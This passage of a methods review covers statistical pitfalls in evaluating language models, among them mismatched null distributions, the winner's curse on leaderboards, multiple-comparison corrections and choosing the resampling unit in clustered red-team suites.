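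The difference can still matter in large samples. Farnia and colleagues prove that the expected logarithm of the Vendi score, which measures variety by how similar outputs are to each other, never falls as the sample grows. On three image collections, the score was still rising at 20,000 images, about the largest number for which they could compute it exactly.

Biases can also fail to cancel when two different calculations use the same sample. Khodagholi and Yousefi (2026), in *One pool, many targets*, compared two formulas for predicting which genes a small RNA molecule suppresses. The more elaborate formula had the stronger correlation with the measurements, by 0.0216. But when they shuffled the data in the same way for both formulas, which removed any real relationship, its correlation was still higher by 0.0242 on average. Testing each correlation against zero would have missed this bias,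 because the two formulas had different null distributions.

### Subsampling to equal sizes

Another remedy is to reduce the larger sample to the size of the smaller one. Ecologists use a repeated version called rarefaction, averaging the measure over many random subsets drawn without replacement. In the entropy example, subsets of 20 from the 200 outputs have the same expected bias as the other model's 20 outputs, so the entropy gap between identical models averages zero.

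Pooling and shuffling single outputs already solves this problem. Subsampling is more useful when the test shuffles larger units of unequal size, such as whole evaluation runs. If one model's runs are mostly short and the other's mostly long, shuffling runs mixes the two, so the shuffled groups lose the bias that separates the real groups. *Review and revamp of compositional data transformation* points out that giving the units a common size keeps them exchangeable if the null hypothesis is true.

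Schloss (2024), in *Rarefaction is currently the best approach to control for uneven sequencing effort*, tested this on microbial communities. Researchers measure a community's diversity by counting DNA sequences, and the counts can vary a hundredfold between samples in one study. Schloss used each of 12 datasets to simulate communities with no real differences, 100 times per dataset. When sample size was unrelated to group, all methods gave about 5% false positives. When the smaller half of the samples formed one group and the larger half the other, only rarefaction consistently stayed near 5% across the measures of diversity.

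Critics object that subsampling discards data. In 2014, McMurdie and Holmes called it "statistically inadmissible" because it omits valid observations, and *Analyzing Immunoglobulin Repertoires* warns that discarding data reduces power. Schloss replied in a reanalysis, *Waste not, want not*, that the 2014 study had drawn only one subset per sample, whereas averaging over many subsets uses far more of the data. Accuracy in grouping similar samples generally varied less with 100 subsets than with one. In the 2024 simulations, rarefaction usually had at least as much power as the alternatives.

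The entropy example supports Schloss on this point. Using a single subset of 20 from the larger sample makes the gap about 40% noisier, because the larger sample's entropy becomes as uncertain as the smaller one's. Averaging over many subsets removes nearly all of that extra noise. But the average still describes what 20 outputs would show, so a difference in rare failures can almost disappear. A failure type with a frequency of 1% appears in 87% of samples of 200 and in only 18% of subsets of 20. Schloss's smallest sample had about 1,800 sequences, so those power results may not hold for a few dozen outputs.

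### Fitted parts held fixed

Many statistics depend on something that researchers fit to data, such as a classifier, a pass mark or a correction for an automatic judge's errors. Resampling the items while keeping this part fixed captures only some of the variance:

total variance = average variance with the fitted part fixed + variance from fitting it again.

The second term belongs in the calculation when the claim is about the training method, or about whether two sets of items differ at all. If a team will use one particular classifier, trained on separate data, the classifier should stay fixed because the quantity of interest is its performance on new items. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026), a study of how models reason with a limited number of tokens, resamples questions but doesn't retrain its predictors or repeat its model selection, and it states that its intervals exclude uncertainty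 from repeating that selection.

Work on automatic judges increasingly includes both terms. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains that an exact correction of a judge's scores is possible if its error rates are known. In practice, researchers estimate those rates from a limited set of human-checked answers. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) resamples that set and the test set separately because both add variance. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) estimates the variance from calibration by repeatedly leaving out part of the human-checked data, then adds it to the ordinary variance. That paper's bootstrap reached about 95% coverage with an estimator that also corrected bias, which wider intervals can't do.

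*Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation* (Alve, 2026) measured how leaving out model fitting affects false positives. Its simulated studies used sensor data to predict a health outcome for 20, 40 or 80 people, with no real relationship between the data and the outcome. The bootstrap resampled people but kept their predicted scores fixed, while the permutation test shuffled the outcomes and retrained the classifier each time. The bootstrap gave false positives in 15.0%, 16.7% and 10.0% of studies at the three sizes, and the permutation test in 10.0%, 3.3% and 2.5%. Across all 140 studies, the bootstrap gave 20 false positives and the permutation test gave 7. Chance would hardly ever produce 20 if the true rate were 5%. The bootstrap's tendency to produce intervals that are too narrow probably explains part of the excess at 20 people, but much less of it at 80.

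### Braun's contamination probes

*Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026), a single-author preprint from August, has several mismatches in one procedure. The procedure looks for contamination, which means that a model saw a benchmark's items during training. Braun trains a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations, to separate suspect items from similar items that the model shouldn't have seen. A probe can also succeed because the two sets differ as text, so the procedure examines how the probe's accuracy changes from layer to layer and subtracts a baseline. To get the baseline, Braun splits the unseen items into two groups and trains a probe to separate them.

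Braun first tested the procedure on simulated activations with no memorisation, using 200 suspect items and 40 to 60 simulated datasets per setting. An item bootstrap with a fixed probe rejected the true null hypothesis in 3.0% to 8.7% of datasets, depending on the setting. A permutation test that refitted the probe to every set of shuffled labels did so in 2.0% to 2.5%. The bootstrap's higher rates fit the variance formula, but they are weak evidence that its false positive rate exceeds 5%. If the true rate were 5%, five or more rejections in 60 datasets (at least 8.3%) would occur 18% of the time. Alve's results are stronger evidence for the same fault.

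Refitting can be fast. Braun's probe uses ridge regression, whose predictions are a fixed matrix multiplied by the labels. The matrix depends on the activations, so the computer calculates it once and multiplies it by each new set of shuffled labels. For 1,000 items per set, 2,000 shuffles took 2.4 seconds after 6.5 seconds of preparation. Refitting a probe without this property would take an estimated 1.9 hours.

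The size of the baseline sample also mattered. A probe trained on fewer items is less accurate, and the loss of accuracy can differ between layers. In one of two simulators, a baseline from half as many items as the main comparison gave a false positive rate of 0.217 (13 of 60 datasets), compared with 0.067 (4 of 60) at matched size. Chance would rarely produce a difference this large. In the other simulator, the results for the two sizes agreed, so the effect of a half-size baseline depends on the data.

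A control can be mismatched in other ways too. Braun tried subtracting the accuracy of a control classifier that used only text features. As the number of features grew from 96 to 1,200, this control became less accurate because it had more to learn from the same items. This made the probe's advantage seem larger and raised the false positive rate from 0.030 to 0.988. Shuffling didn't correct the problem because it removed the textual difference between the sets, so neither classifier had a difference to detect.

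A further problem, not seen in the simulations, appeared when Braun applied the procedure to real models. One had 1.4 billion parameters, and its developers had deliberately added randomly chosen benchmark items to its training data. One of Braun's four comparisons gave p = 0.0075. The permutation test had refitted the probe but kept the baseline fixed, although the baseline depended on a random split of the unseen items. Over eight repeats of the split, the baseline's standard deviation was 1.30 to 1.56 times that of the null distribution.

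Braun then added random noise with the baseline's variance to the null distribution, and the p-value rose from 0.0075 to 0.0745. A normal approximation gives nearly the same p-value. A one-sided p-value of 0.0075 corresponds to 2.43 standard deviations. The baseline's standard deviation in this comparison was 1.31 times the null's, so the combined standard deviation is √(1 + 1.31²) = 1.65 times the null's. The result is therefore 1.47 combined standard deviations from zero, which gives a p-value of about 0.07.

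The corrected p-value is uncertain because eight splits give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation. If the baseline's errors are normally distributed, the 95% interval for that estimate allows p-values from about 0.03 to 0.20. Braun acknowledges that the correction also treats the baseline's error as independent of the rest of the statistic, although both use some of the same items. Still, the other comparisons cast doubt on the original finding. The significant result came from items the model had seen 7 times, but the matching test on items seen 50 times gave p = 0.21 even before the correction.

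Simulations can establish that a test fails, because the researcher knows that the null hypothesis is true, but they can't show that it works on data unlike the simulated data. In Braun's simulations, the feature used to split the unseen items closely tracked the differences between them, so the baseline was stable. On real text, the available feature tracked those differences poorly and the baseline was unstable. Making the feature equally poor in a simulation reproduced the instability. The ten audits of small real models revealed this source of variance, but they can't measure a false positive rate. Their non-significant results also don't show that the models had memorised nothing, since the procedure could have missed a weak effect.

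### Choosing again in every shuffle

When researchers try several analyses and report the best, that choice is part of the statistic, so a matched null distribution has to be built by repeating the choice in every resample. For example, a researcher might compare two identical models on separate large samples of outputs, which an automatic judge rates from 0 to 100. If the pass mark is fixed in advance at the median rating, the gap in pass rates is significant at the 5% level when it exceeds 0.98 × √(2/n), where n is the number of outputs per model. If the researcher instead picks the pass mark that makes the gap largest, the gap exceeds this cut-off about 29% of the time. Shuffling the model labels and picking the pass mark again in every shuffle brings the false positive rate back to 5%.

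Alve tested this with a choice among classifiers. In simulated studies of 40 people with no real effect, one permutation test kept the winning classifier and retrained only that one on each set of shuffled outcomes. The other repeated the whole competition in every shuffle:

| Candidate classifiers | Winner kept | Competition repeated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| 4 | 10.0% | 3.3% |
| 8 | 24.0% | 4.0% |

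Each row is based on only 25 to 30 simulated studies. The 24.0% rate is six false positives in 25 studies. If the true rate were 5%, six or more would occur about once in 800 times, so keeping the winner clearly inflated the rate. The 4.0% rate is one false positive in 25 and is consistent with a true rate from 0.1% to 20%. The case for repeating the competition therefore depends mainly on the ranking argument, which applies if the outcomes are exchangeable between people and every dataset goes through the same complete analysis.

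The complete analysis includes steps that researchers may not think of as choices. Alve divided people into training and test groups with similar proportions of positive outcomes, so the division depended on the outcomes. Keeping the original groups during shuffling gave a null distribution with an average of 0.471, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5, which made the observed score look more impressive than it was. Forming new groups in every shuffle brought the average close to 0.5.

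On real data, repeating the choice made no visible difference to the conclusion. In a study of 55 people whose movements predicted depression with a score of 0.928, both tests gave p = 0.042. But the comparison used only 23 shuffles, so the smallest possible p-value was 1/24, or 0.042, and it couldn't have shown a difference between two p-values below that.

A null distribution accounts only for the choices that the researcher has written into the resampling procedure. If a team changes its prompts or drops a metric after seeing early results, shuffling the final analysis doesn't account for those decisions. Alve's remedies are to settle the analysis before seeing the data or to test it on a new group of people. For an evaluation suite, the equivalent of a new group is a set of prompts that weren't used to develop the analysis.

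## Top scores, worst categories and many comparisons

Choosing a classifier or a pass mark after seeing the results distorts a test, and choosing a model that way also distorts the score itself. Each model's pass rate on a random suite is an unbiased estimate, but the highest of several pass rates is too high on average, because the model that comes first has often had good luck with the items. Statisticians call this the *winner's curse*, a name from oil-lease auctions, where the highest bidder was often the company that had most overestimated the oil.

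### How large the excess is

Suppose two models have the same true pass rate. The higher of their scores equals the average of the two scores plus half the absolute gap between them. Since the average is unbiased, the whole excess comes from the gap:

expected excess = half the average absolute gap.

If two independent models each pass half of all prompts, their scores on a sample of ten prompts differ by 17.6 points on average, so the winner's score is on average 8.8 points too high. If the difference is roughly normal with standard error s, its average size is 0.80s, and the winner's score is too high by half that, or 0.40s. With 50 prompts, s is 10 points and the winner's score is about 4 points too high on average.

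The excess grows with the number of candidates. These figures assume that every model has a true pass rate of 50%, that the suite has 50 items and that scores are roughly normal:

| Equally able models | Excess of the top score, independent models | Excess if scores have a correlation of 0.5 | Coverage of the winner's 95% interval, independent models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.0 points | 2.8 points | 95% |
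| 5 | 8.2 points | 5.8 points | 88% |
| 10 | 10.9 points | 7.7 points | 78% |
| 20 | 13.2 points | 9.3 points | 60% |

The intervals in the last column have correct coverage for any model chosen in advance. When the model is instead the higher scorer of two, coverage stays at 95%, but almost every miss is an overestimate. Correlation between the models' scores reduces the overestimation because luck shared by all the models doesn't affect which one scores highest.

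Picking the worst harm category has the same effect in the other direction. Suppose a red-team suite has ten categories with 20 attempts each, and the true attack success rate is 10% in all of them. The highest observed rate averages 21%, so the worst category looks about twice as dangerous as it is. The most successful of ten attack templates, each tried on its own 20 prompts, would look equally exaggerated. (Counting a prompt as broken if any of the ten attacks succeeds is a different matter, because it changes what the rate measures.)

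This can happen without training a model. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) says that if several prompts are equally good, the one with the best agreement score on a labelled dataset probably came first because of which items were sampled. Repeated selection makes the problem worse. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) studies systems that repeatedly propose new candidates, score them on a fixed set of items and keep the best. After 19 generations, the gain measured on the selection items exceeded the gain on 300 held-out items by 10.8 points with 16 selection items, 6.1 with 64 and 1.8 with 256. Sampling noise halves when the number of items quadruples, and the excess shrank at roughly that rate or faster.

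### Why the ordinary bootstrap misjudges a maximum

Bootstrapping the whole leaderboard and picking a winner in every resample does not measure the excess correctly. A short calculation for two equally able models shows why.

Let d be the observed gap between the models and s its standard error. In each resample, the gap is d plus new noise of about the same size as the original noise. The researcher finds the winner of the resample and subtracts that model's score on the full suite from its score in the resample. Averaged over many resamples, the result is

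estimated excess = s × φ(d/s),

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve. If d is zero, this gives 0.40s, which is correct. But two equally able models seldom have exactly equal scores. If the observed gap is one standard error, the estimate is 0.24s, and at two standard errors it is 0.05s. The bootstrap treats the accidental gap as a real one, so the same model wins most of the resamples and the competition looks less close than it was.

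Over many suites, the estimate averages 0.28s, or 71% of the true excess. Larger suites don't help, because d and s shrink together and their ratio varies just as much. The simpler correction, which compares the average resampled maximum with the observed maximum, recovers only 41%, as it did for the absolute gap between two pass rates.

Textbooks usually illustrate this failure with the largest value in a sample. *CLT and Edgeworth Expansion for m-out-of-n Bootstrap Estimators of The Studentized Median* (2025) gives a short proof for numbers drawn uniformly between zero and an unknown limit. In large samples, the bootstrap maximum equals the observed maximum at least 63% of the time, whereas the maxima of two fresh samples are almost never exactly equal. A leaderboard's maximum is over models rather than items, but drawing smaller resamples helps with both. According to Horowitz (2018),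 another survey called *Bootstrap Methods in Econometrics*, Swanepoel worked out in 1986 when smaller resamples work for the largest value.

### Drawing fewer items than the suite holds

The *m-out-of-N bootstrap* draws m items from a suite of N, with m smaller than N. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, use it to correct the scores on public leaderboards:

1. Choose m. They take N to the power 0.9, rounded down, which gives 268 for a suite of 500 and 33 for a suite of 50.
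2. Draw m items with replacement, and copy every model's result on each item drawn.
3. Rank the models on these m items and find the winner.
4. Subtract the winner's score on the full suite from its score on the m items.
5. Repeat 5,000 times and average the differences.
6. Multiply the average by √(m/N), because scores on m items are noisier than scores on N.
7. Subtract the result from the published top score.

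The same steps work for second place and every later position. Smaller resamples have more noise, which swamps an accidental gap between two models, so near-equals take turns at winning as they would on new suites. For two equally able models, the method recovers on average a fraction

1/√(1 + m/N)

of the excess. That is 71% for the ordinary bootstrap, where m equals N, and 81% when m is 268 and N is 500. Xu and colleagues' simulations fit this formula well. With two models half a point apart on 500 tasks, resamples of 268 removed 82% of the excess and resamples of 41 removed 96%.

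The theory requires m/N to approach zero as the suite grows, but in a small suite m is still a large share of N. For forty prompts, the rule gives m = 27 and the formula gives 77%, which is only slightly better than the ordinary bootstrap.

### Fourteen leaderboards

Xu and colleagues applied the method to 14 benchmarks from five families. The adjustments to the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points and exceeded one point in seven benchmarks. The researchers also put models in the same tier when their order could not be determined from the tasks. The top tier had more than one model in 12 of the 14 benchmarks.

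| Benchmark | Tasks | Entries | Top score | Adjustment, in points | Entries in the leading tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench, instruction following | 50 | 81 | 86.8% | 3.86 | 19 |
| Tau2, airline customer service | 50 | 7 | 69.0% | 3.07 | 5 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 79.2% | 0.90 | 13 |
| Tau2, telecom customer service | 114 | 7 | 98.2% | 0.18 | 1 |
| WildBench | 988 | 63 | 79.8% | 0.09 | 2 |

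SWE-bench Verified tests AI systems on fixing real software issues. In a snapshot from February 2026, two entries tied for first place. The adjustment for first place alone was 1.12 points, and averaging it with the adjustment for second place gave both leaders an adjustment of 0.90 points. The tied leaders won 30.5% and 29.0% of the resamples, and the entry in third place won 26.4%. The leading tier has 13 entries when it is based on intervals that hold 80% of each entry's resampled ranks, and it would have 29 with 99% intervals.

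The top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times during 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than the estimated inflation in the current leaders' scores. Xu and colleagues conclude that a new leader should win by more than this inflation, known as the winner's curse. That threshold isn't quite right, because the previous leader's score was inflated too and some of the inflation cancels. A paired test gives a clearer answer. The exact sign test requires a lead of at least six tasks, and the median increase was four tasks out of 500, or 0.8 points.

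To check the correction, Xu and colleagues split each benchmark's tasks into random halves 200 times. They ranked the entries and computed the adjustment on one half, then scored the same entries on the other half. The correction reduced the winner's average error across the 14 benchmarks from 2.38 points to 0.73. For SWE-bench Verified, the error fell from 1.96 points to 0.18. The errors would be smaller on the full leaderboards, because a half-size suite has about 1.4 times the excess of a full one.

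The correction's effect varied a good deal around the average. On LiveBench's instruction-following tasks, it reduced the error only from 7.83 points to 3.22. On two benchmarks, it made the average error larger. The error went from 0.22 points too high to 0.41 too low on Tau2's telecom tasks, and from 0.24 too high to 0.61 too low on the pooled LiveBench score.

A simulation modelled on SWE-bench Verified compared several corrections when the true pass rates were known:

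| Correction | Average error of the winner's score, in points | Typical (root-mean-square) error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | +1.41 | 1.97 |
| Ordinary bootstrap | +0.46 | 1.62 |
| m-out-of-N bootstrap | +0.21 | 1.55 |
| Repeated sample splitting | +0.06 | 1.64 |

All three corrections remove most of the bias but little of the noise, so a corrected score from one leaderboard is still likely to be wrong by a point or more in either direction. Adding tasks would reduce both bias and noise, but slowly. Xu and colleagues estimate that SWE-bench Verified would need about 630 tasks to cut the expected inflation to one point and about 2,500 to cut it to half a point.

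### When the leader is clear

In both of the benchmarks that the correction made worse, one entry won over 94% of the resamples. Xu and colleagues explain the problem with a small example. Two models with true pass rates of 50% and 60% attempt 500 tasks. The better model nearly always wins, so its score is inflated by only 0.008 points on average. The correction still subtracts 0.18 points, because the worse model sometimes wins by luck in resamples of 268 tasks. With resamples of 41 tasks, this happens much more often, and the correction subtracts 0.82 points.

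The choice of resample size, m, is therefore a compromise. Small resamples treat accidental gaps as noise, which is right for near-ties, but they also treat real gaps as noise. For most of the 14 benchmarks, varying m changed the adjustment only moderately. On SWE-bench Verified, the adjustment for first place rose from 1.12 to 1.91 points when resamples shrank from 268 tasks to 12. For the pooled LiveBench score, which has a clear leader, it rose from 0.12 to 2.58. Xu and colleagues fixed their rule for m before looking at the results, and in every benchmark the rule gave the smallest adjustment of any size they tried.

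The proof behind the method makes two assumptions that real leaderboards don't meet. The first is that tasks are independent draws from one population. Treating Tau2's telecom tasks as three groups of related issues, for example, raised the adjustment from 0.18 to 1.05 points, although three groups are too few for a reliable estimate. The second is that models fall into tiers of exactly equal ability with clear gaps between the tiers. Exact ties are unlikely, but *Using the bootstrap to quantify the authority of an empirical ranking* (2009) notes that two values can be so close that they are effectively tied in a small or moderate sample. When the true gap is about as large as the noise, the correction can be too small or too large, and we can't tell which from the data.

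### Candidates that nobody sees

A leaderboard bootstrap can only rerun the comparison among the entries on the leaderboard. If a company tests many versions of a model and submits the best, the other versions are not in the table, so the bootstrap cannot account for the luck involved in choosing among them. Singh and colleagues documented in 2025 that Meta had tested 27 variants of Llama 4 on one public platform before a release.

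Since outsiders can't know how many variants a company tried, Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculate how many it could have tried before its published lead stopped being significant. That number depends on how similar the variants' scores are. In one illustration, 27 variants needed the same significance cut-off as 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on the assumed correlation.

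The correlation between models' scores is easy to get wrong. In a family of closely related models that Yang and Chen trained, the correlation between models was 0.90 for results on individual items but only 0.46 for overall scores. The overall score weighted two benchmarks equally, so the smaller one contributed 91% of the variance with under 9% of the items. Among 27 equally able variants, the top score is expected to exceed their shared true score by about 0.6 standard errors if the correlation is 0.90, and by about 1.5 if it is 0.46.

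Yang and Chen also tested 394 claims that one model on the Open LLM Leaderboard beats the model ranked just below it. Only three passed an ordinary test, even before any allowance for hidden variants. This is partly because the 395 models are sorted by score, so neighbours are bound to be close. The audit is therefore little evidence about models fifty places apart.

### Fresh items and wider intervals

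The most direct remedy is to score the winner again on prompts that weren't used to choose it. This takes little compute, because only one model has to run on the new prompts. If new prompts aren't available, a team can choose the winner on one part of its suite and report its score on the other, but splitting forty prompts in half leaves only twenty for the reported score.

Repeated splitting uses the data more fully. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) starts from a fixed shortlist of prompts or programs and repeatedly splits a separate pool of items in two, using one part to set a weight for every candidate and the other to score them. The average over splits estimates how well the selection rule performs, and a bootstrap over items gives an interval. The proof requires the weights to change smoothly with the scores, so it doesn't cover picking the top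 candidate outright. In the main experiments, the weights are also very even. A candidate that scores 80% gets only 22% more weight than one that scores 60%, so the result is closer to an average of the shortlist than to the performance of its best member.

Another approach keeps all the data and widens the interval to allow for the selection. Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2024) base their interval on the distribution of the winner's score given that it won. According to *Valuing Winners* (2026), this interval can become infinitely long when the leading candidates are close. The hybrid version by Andrews and colleagues prevents this by combining it with an interval that covers all candidates at once. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) criticises some of the other methods because their intervals stay just as wide when the winner is obvious. Bakshi, Gao and colleagues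 (2026), in *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity*, add a little randomness to the choice of winner and report shorter intervals as a result. Under any of these methods, a near-tie on a small suite still leaves a wide interval.

### Twenty chances to find a difference

Researchers also select when they compare two models in many categories and report the ones that differ. If the models are equally good and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive in 20 tests at the 5% level is

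1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%.

Comparing every pair of models quickly adds up to 20 tests, because seven models make 21 pairs and 20 models make 190. The chance of a false positive is even higher when each test already reports too many differences. With ten continuously scored items per category, the percentile interval has a false positive rate of about 9.6%, which raises the chance of at least one false positive in 20 categories to 87%.

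The *family-wise error rate* is the probability of any false positive in a set of tests. The Bonferroni correction keeps it at or below 5% by dividing 5% by the number of tests, so each of 20 tests must be significant at the 0.25% level. On pass/fail items, the exact sign test then needs ten wins to none instead of six. A suite of 100 prompts in 20 categories of five therefore can't show a significant difference in any single category, with or without the correction.

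Bonferroni is valid however the tests are related, but it can be stricter than necessary. If model A was lucky with its items, it will look good against B, C and D together, so the three comparisons are correlated. For 20 tests, the cut-off that keeps the family-wise rate at 5% is 3.02 standard errors if the tests are independent, but only the ordinary 1.96 if they always give the same result.

In *Exact and Approximate Stepdown Methods for Multiple Hypothesis Testing*, Romano and Wolf use resampling to find the right cut-off between these extremes. A bootstrap version for an evaluation suite works as follows.

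1. For every comparison, divide the difference by its standard error.
2. Resample the items, keeping all models' results on each item together, and recompute every difference and standard error.
3. Subtract the observed difference from each resampled one before dividing, so that the resampled values centre on zero.
4. Record the largest absolute value across all comparisons in each resample, and take the 95th percentile of these maxima as the cut-off.
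5. Report every comparison that exceeds the cut-off, then repeat step 4 with the remaining comparisons until no more exceed it.

Step 2 preserves the correlations without having to estimate them. The centring in step 3, which *Outcome-wide longitudinal designs for causal inference* (2018) also describes, follows Hall and Wilson's first guideline for bootstrap tests. Step 5 adds power because the maximum of fewer values is smaller. If five of 20 independent comparisons pass the first round, the cut-off for the other 15 falls from 3.02 to 2.93. According to *Simultaneous inference for linear mixed model parameters* (2019), the procedure controls the family-wise rate under suitable conditions, even when some of the differences are real.

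### Why the correction is unstable on small suites

The ordinary bootstrap fails for a maximum over models because the observed gaps between models distort which one scores highest in the resamples. The centring in step 3 removes that problem here, but the cut-off is still hard to estimate. With 20 comparisons, each one should exceed the cut-off in only about one suite in 400, and ten or fifteen items contain little information about values that rare. Dividing by a standard error adds to the difficulty, because a few resamples have very small standard errors and produce enormous values, which push the cut-off up. On pass/fail items, standard errors of zero cause the same trouble as in the studentized bootstrap.

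Arawjo measured the family-wise error rate with 500 simulated suites per setting. The pass/fail results come from real benchmarks with three or five models, and the continuous ones from synthetic scores with three to 20:

| Items | Romano–Wolf, pass/fail | Shaffer, pass/fail | Romano–Wolf, continuous | Westfall–Young, continuous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.8% | 0.4% | – | – |
| 15 | 4.6% | 0.7% | 1.2% | 4.9% |
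| 30 | 2.5% | 1.9% | 2.9% | 4.7% |
| 50 | 3.4% | 2.9% | 4.1% | 4.9% |
| 100 | 4.3% | 3.7% | 5.0% | 5.1% |

On pass/fail items, the Romano–Wolf method's false positive rate starts too high, falls to half the nominal level and then rises again. On continuous scores with 15 items, the rate is far too low, which reduces power. Arawjo advises using the method only with at least 30 items. Even then, Arawjo recommends another method for lopsided pass/fail data, where any model has fewer than five passes or fewer than five failures. Many red-team suites would be this lopsided.

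Westfall and Young's older procedure also uses the largest value across comparisons, but Arawjo's version shuffles labels instead of drawing items with replacement. Its false positive rate stayed close to 5% on continuous scores at every size, so the problem there comes from the bootstrap, not from using a maximum. On synthetic pass/fail data, however, the rate reached 6.9% with 50 items.

For small suites, Arawjo recommends Shaffer's procedure, which adjusts ordinary p-values and does no resampling of its own. It uses the fact that some combinations of results are impossible, because if models A and B differ, C can't be equal to both. With three models, the smallest p-value must be below 5%/3, or about 1.7%. Once it passes, at most one of the other two pairs can be truly equal, so each of them needs only a p-value below 5%. This simpler procedure seems to lose little power. In the real pass/fail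 data, averaged over all sizes, it separated the best model from every other 15.1% of the time, compared with 14.3% for Romano–Wolf.

All of these corrections make real differences harder to find, and *Recent Developments in Inference* (2021) warns that controlling the family-wise error rate may be too strict for experiments with many conditions and outcomes. A team can avoid much of this loss of statistical power by naming one main comparison before running the suite.

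The corrections also don't remove the winner's curse from the differences that remain significant. Suppose a category has 50 items and the gap between two models has a standard error of 10 points. With a cut-off of 3.02 standard errors, only an observed gap above 30 points is significant. If the true gap is 15 points, the test detects it only when the observed gap is at least twice that size.

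## Choosing the unit to resample

The methods so far mostly treat the items in a suite as independent draws, but in many suites they aren't independent. Red-teamers often write one attack template and fill it with different harmful requests, and evaluators may run each prompt several times. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) notes that adversarial benchmarks often contain prompts built around the same vulnerabilities, and that near-duplicates add little information beyond the first. A suite with hundreds of results can therefore contain very few independent ones.

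### The unit depends on the claim

An *independent unit* is something that a new suite would draw afresh, together with all the results that depend on it. Suppose a red-team suite has five attack templates, 20 variants of each template and three runs of each variant. That makes 100 prompts and 300 results, or rows. The right unit depends on what the researcher wants to claim:

- If the claim is about exactly these 100 prompts, only the model's answers vary, so the researcher resamples runs within each prompt.
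- If it is about more variants of the same five templates, the researcher resamples prompts within each template and keeps the three runs of a prompt together.
- If it is about new templates or attack families, the researcher resamples whole templates.

*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 495,936 responses from 24 language models to requests for help with gaining or removing power. Its bootstrap treats the prompts as a sample of possible requests and resamples all versions of a prompt together, across languages and models. The sample size is therefore the number of prompts, which can be small even when there are half a million responses. The bootstrap holds the 24 models fixed, so the results describe only those models.

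For most of their broader claims, Martorell and colleagues treat the models as a sample too. The odds of refusing a power-related request were 2.3 times as high for models from Chinese developers as for models from US ones. With only 12 models from each country, the p-value was 0.067, or 0.081 after a correction for the small number of models. More prompts would have done little to settle whether the difference holds beyond these 24 models.

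### Resampling 300 rows, 100 prompts or 5 templates

To put numbers on the red-team example, suppose that attacks succeed half the time overall. Differences between templates account for 10% of the variance in single results, differences between variants of a template for 30%, and the model's randomness for the other 60%. A single result has variance 0.25, so the average over the suite has variance

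0.25 × (0.10/5 + 0.30/100 + 0.60/300) = 0.00625,

which gives a standard error of 7.9 percentage points. Most of it comes from the first term, because there are only five templates. For a claim about new variants of the same templates, that term drops out and the standard error is 3.5 points. For a claim about these 100 prompts alone, it is 2.2 points.

The *design effect* shows how much clustering increases the variance of an average. For clusters of m results with a correlation of ρ between results in the same cluster, it is

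1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Two runs of the same prompt share a template and a variant, and their results have a correlation of 0.40, which gives a design effect of 1.8 for three runs. The averages of two prompts from the same template have a correlation of 0.17, which gives a design effect of 4.2 for 20 prompts. The two design effects together multiply the variance by 7.5, so the 300 rows give only as much information as 40 independent results. Unlimited variants and runs would raise that number only to 50.

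For a claim about new templates, the three bootstraps perform as follows, under a normal approximation:

| Resampled unit | Number of units | Typical bootstrap standard error | 95% intervals that miss the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rows | 300 | 2.9 points | 48% |
| Prompts | 100 | 3.8 points | 35% |
| Templates | 5 | 7.1 points | 15% |

Resampling prompts is reasonable for the narrower claim about the same five templates. It is slightly too cautious there, with a miss rate of about 4%, because it lets the mix of templates vary.

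### How much clustering matters in practice

Miller compared ordinary standard errors with ones that allow for clusters of related questions. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times as large. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which translates each mathematics question into several languages, and 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test. If the clusters within each test were equal in size, these ratios would imply correlations of roughly 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 between scores in the same cluster, so a researcher can't assume one correlation for every suite.

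Even a weak correlation within groups widens an interval noticeably. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) compared research ideas from four models in 1,200 pairs, with six pairs for each of 200 sets of background literature. Resampling the sets instead of the pairs made the intervals 11% to 27% wider, which corresponds to correlations of about 0.05 to 0.12 between pairs from the same set. The ranking of the models stayed the same in all 10,000 resamples, so the choice of unit did not affect it.

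The consequences can be more serious for a safety claim. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that requiring 299 prompts without a harmful answer keeps the risk of wrongly clearing a model with a 1% harm rate below 5%, assuming the trials are approximately independent. AdvBench has 520 harmful requests, well above this threshold if they are independent. If they came in groups of five with a within-group correlation of 0.25, the design effect would be 2, and the 520 prompts would be equivalent to about 260 independent ones, fewer than the 299 required.

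Finding the clusters takes some judgement, since prompts with different identifiers may be paraphrases of one question. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) groups each prompt with its paraphrases and all the answers to them. In one of its test sets, this reduces 195 identifiers to 75 independent prompts.

### Too few groups to resample

Resampling templates includes the right source of variation, but five templates give a poor estimate of how much templates differ. If template averages are normally distributed, the usual standard error falls between 35% and 167% of its true value in 95% of suites. The bootstrap doesn't account for this uncertainty, and its variance is also too small by a factor of (n − 1)/n, which is 4/5 for five templates. Miller's formula for clustered standard errors doesn't solve the problem, because for clusters of equal size it gives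 almost the same number as a bootstrap over clusters.

With three templates, a resample has a 1/27 (3.7%) chance of drawing the lowest-scoring template all three times. Since this is more than 2.5%, the 95% percentile interval starts at the lowest template average, and by the same argument it ends at the highest. The interval therefore misses the true value whenever all three averages fall on the same side of that value. If each average is equally likely to fall on either side, this happens a quarter of the time.

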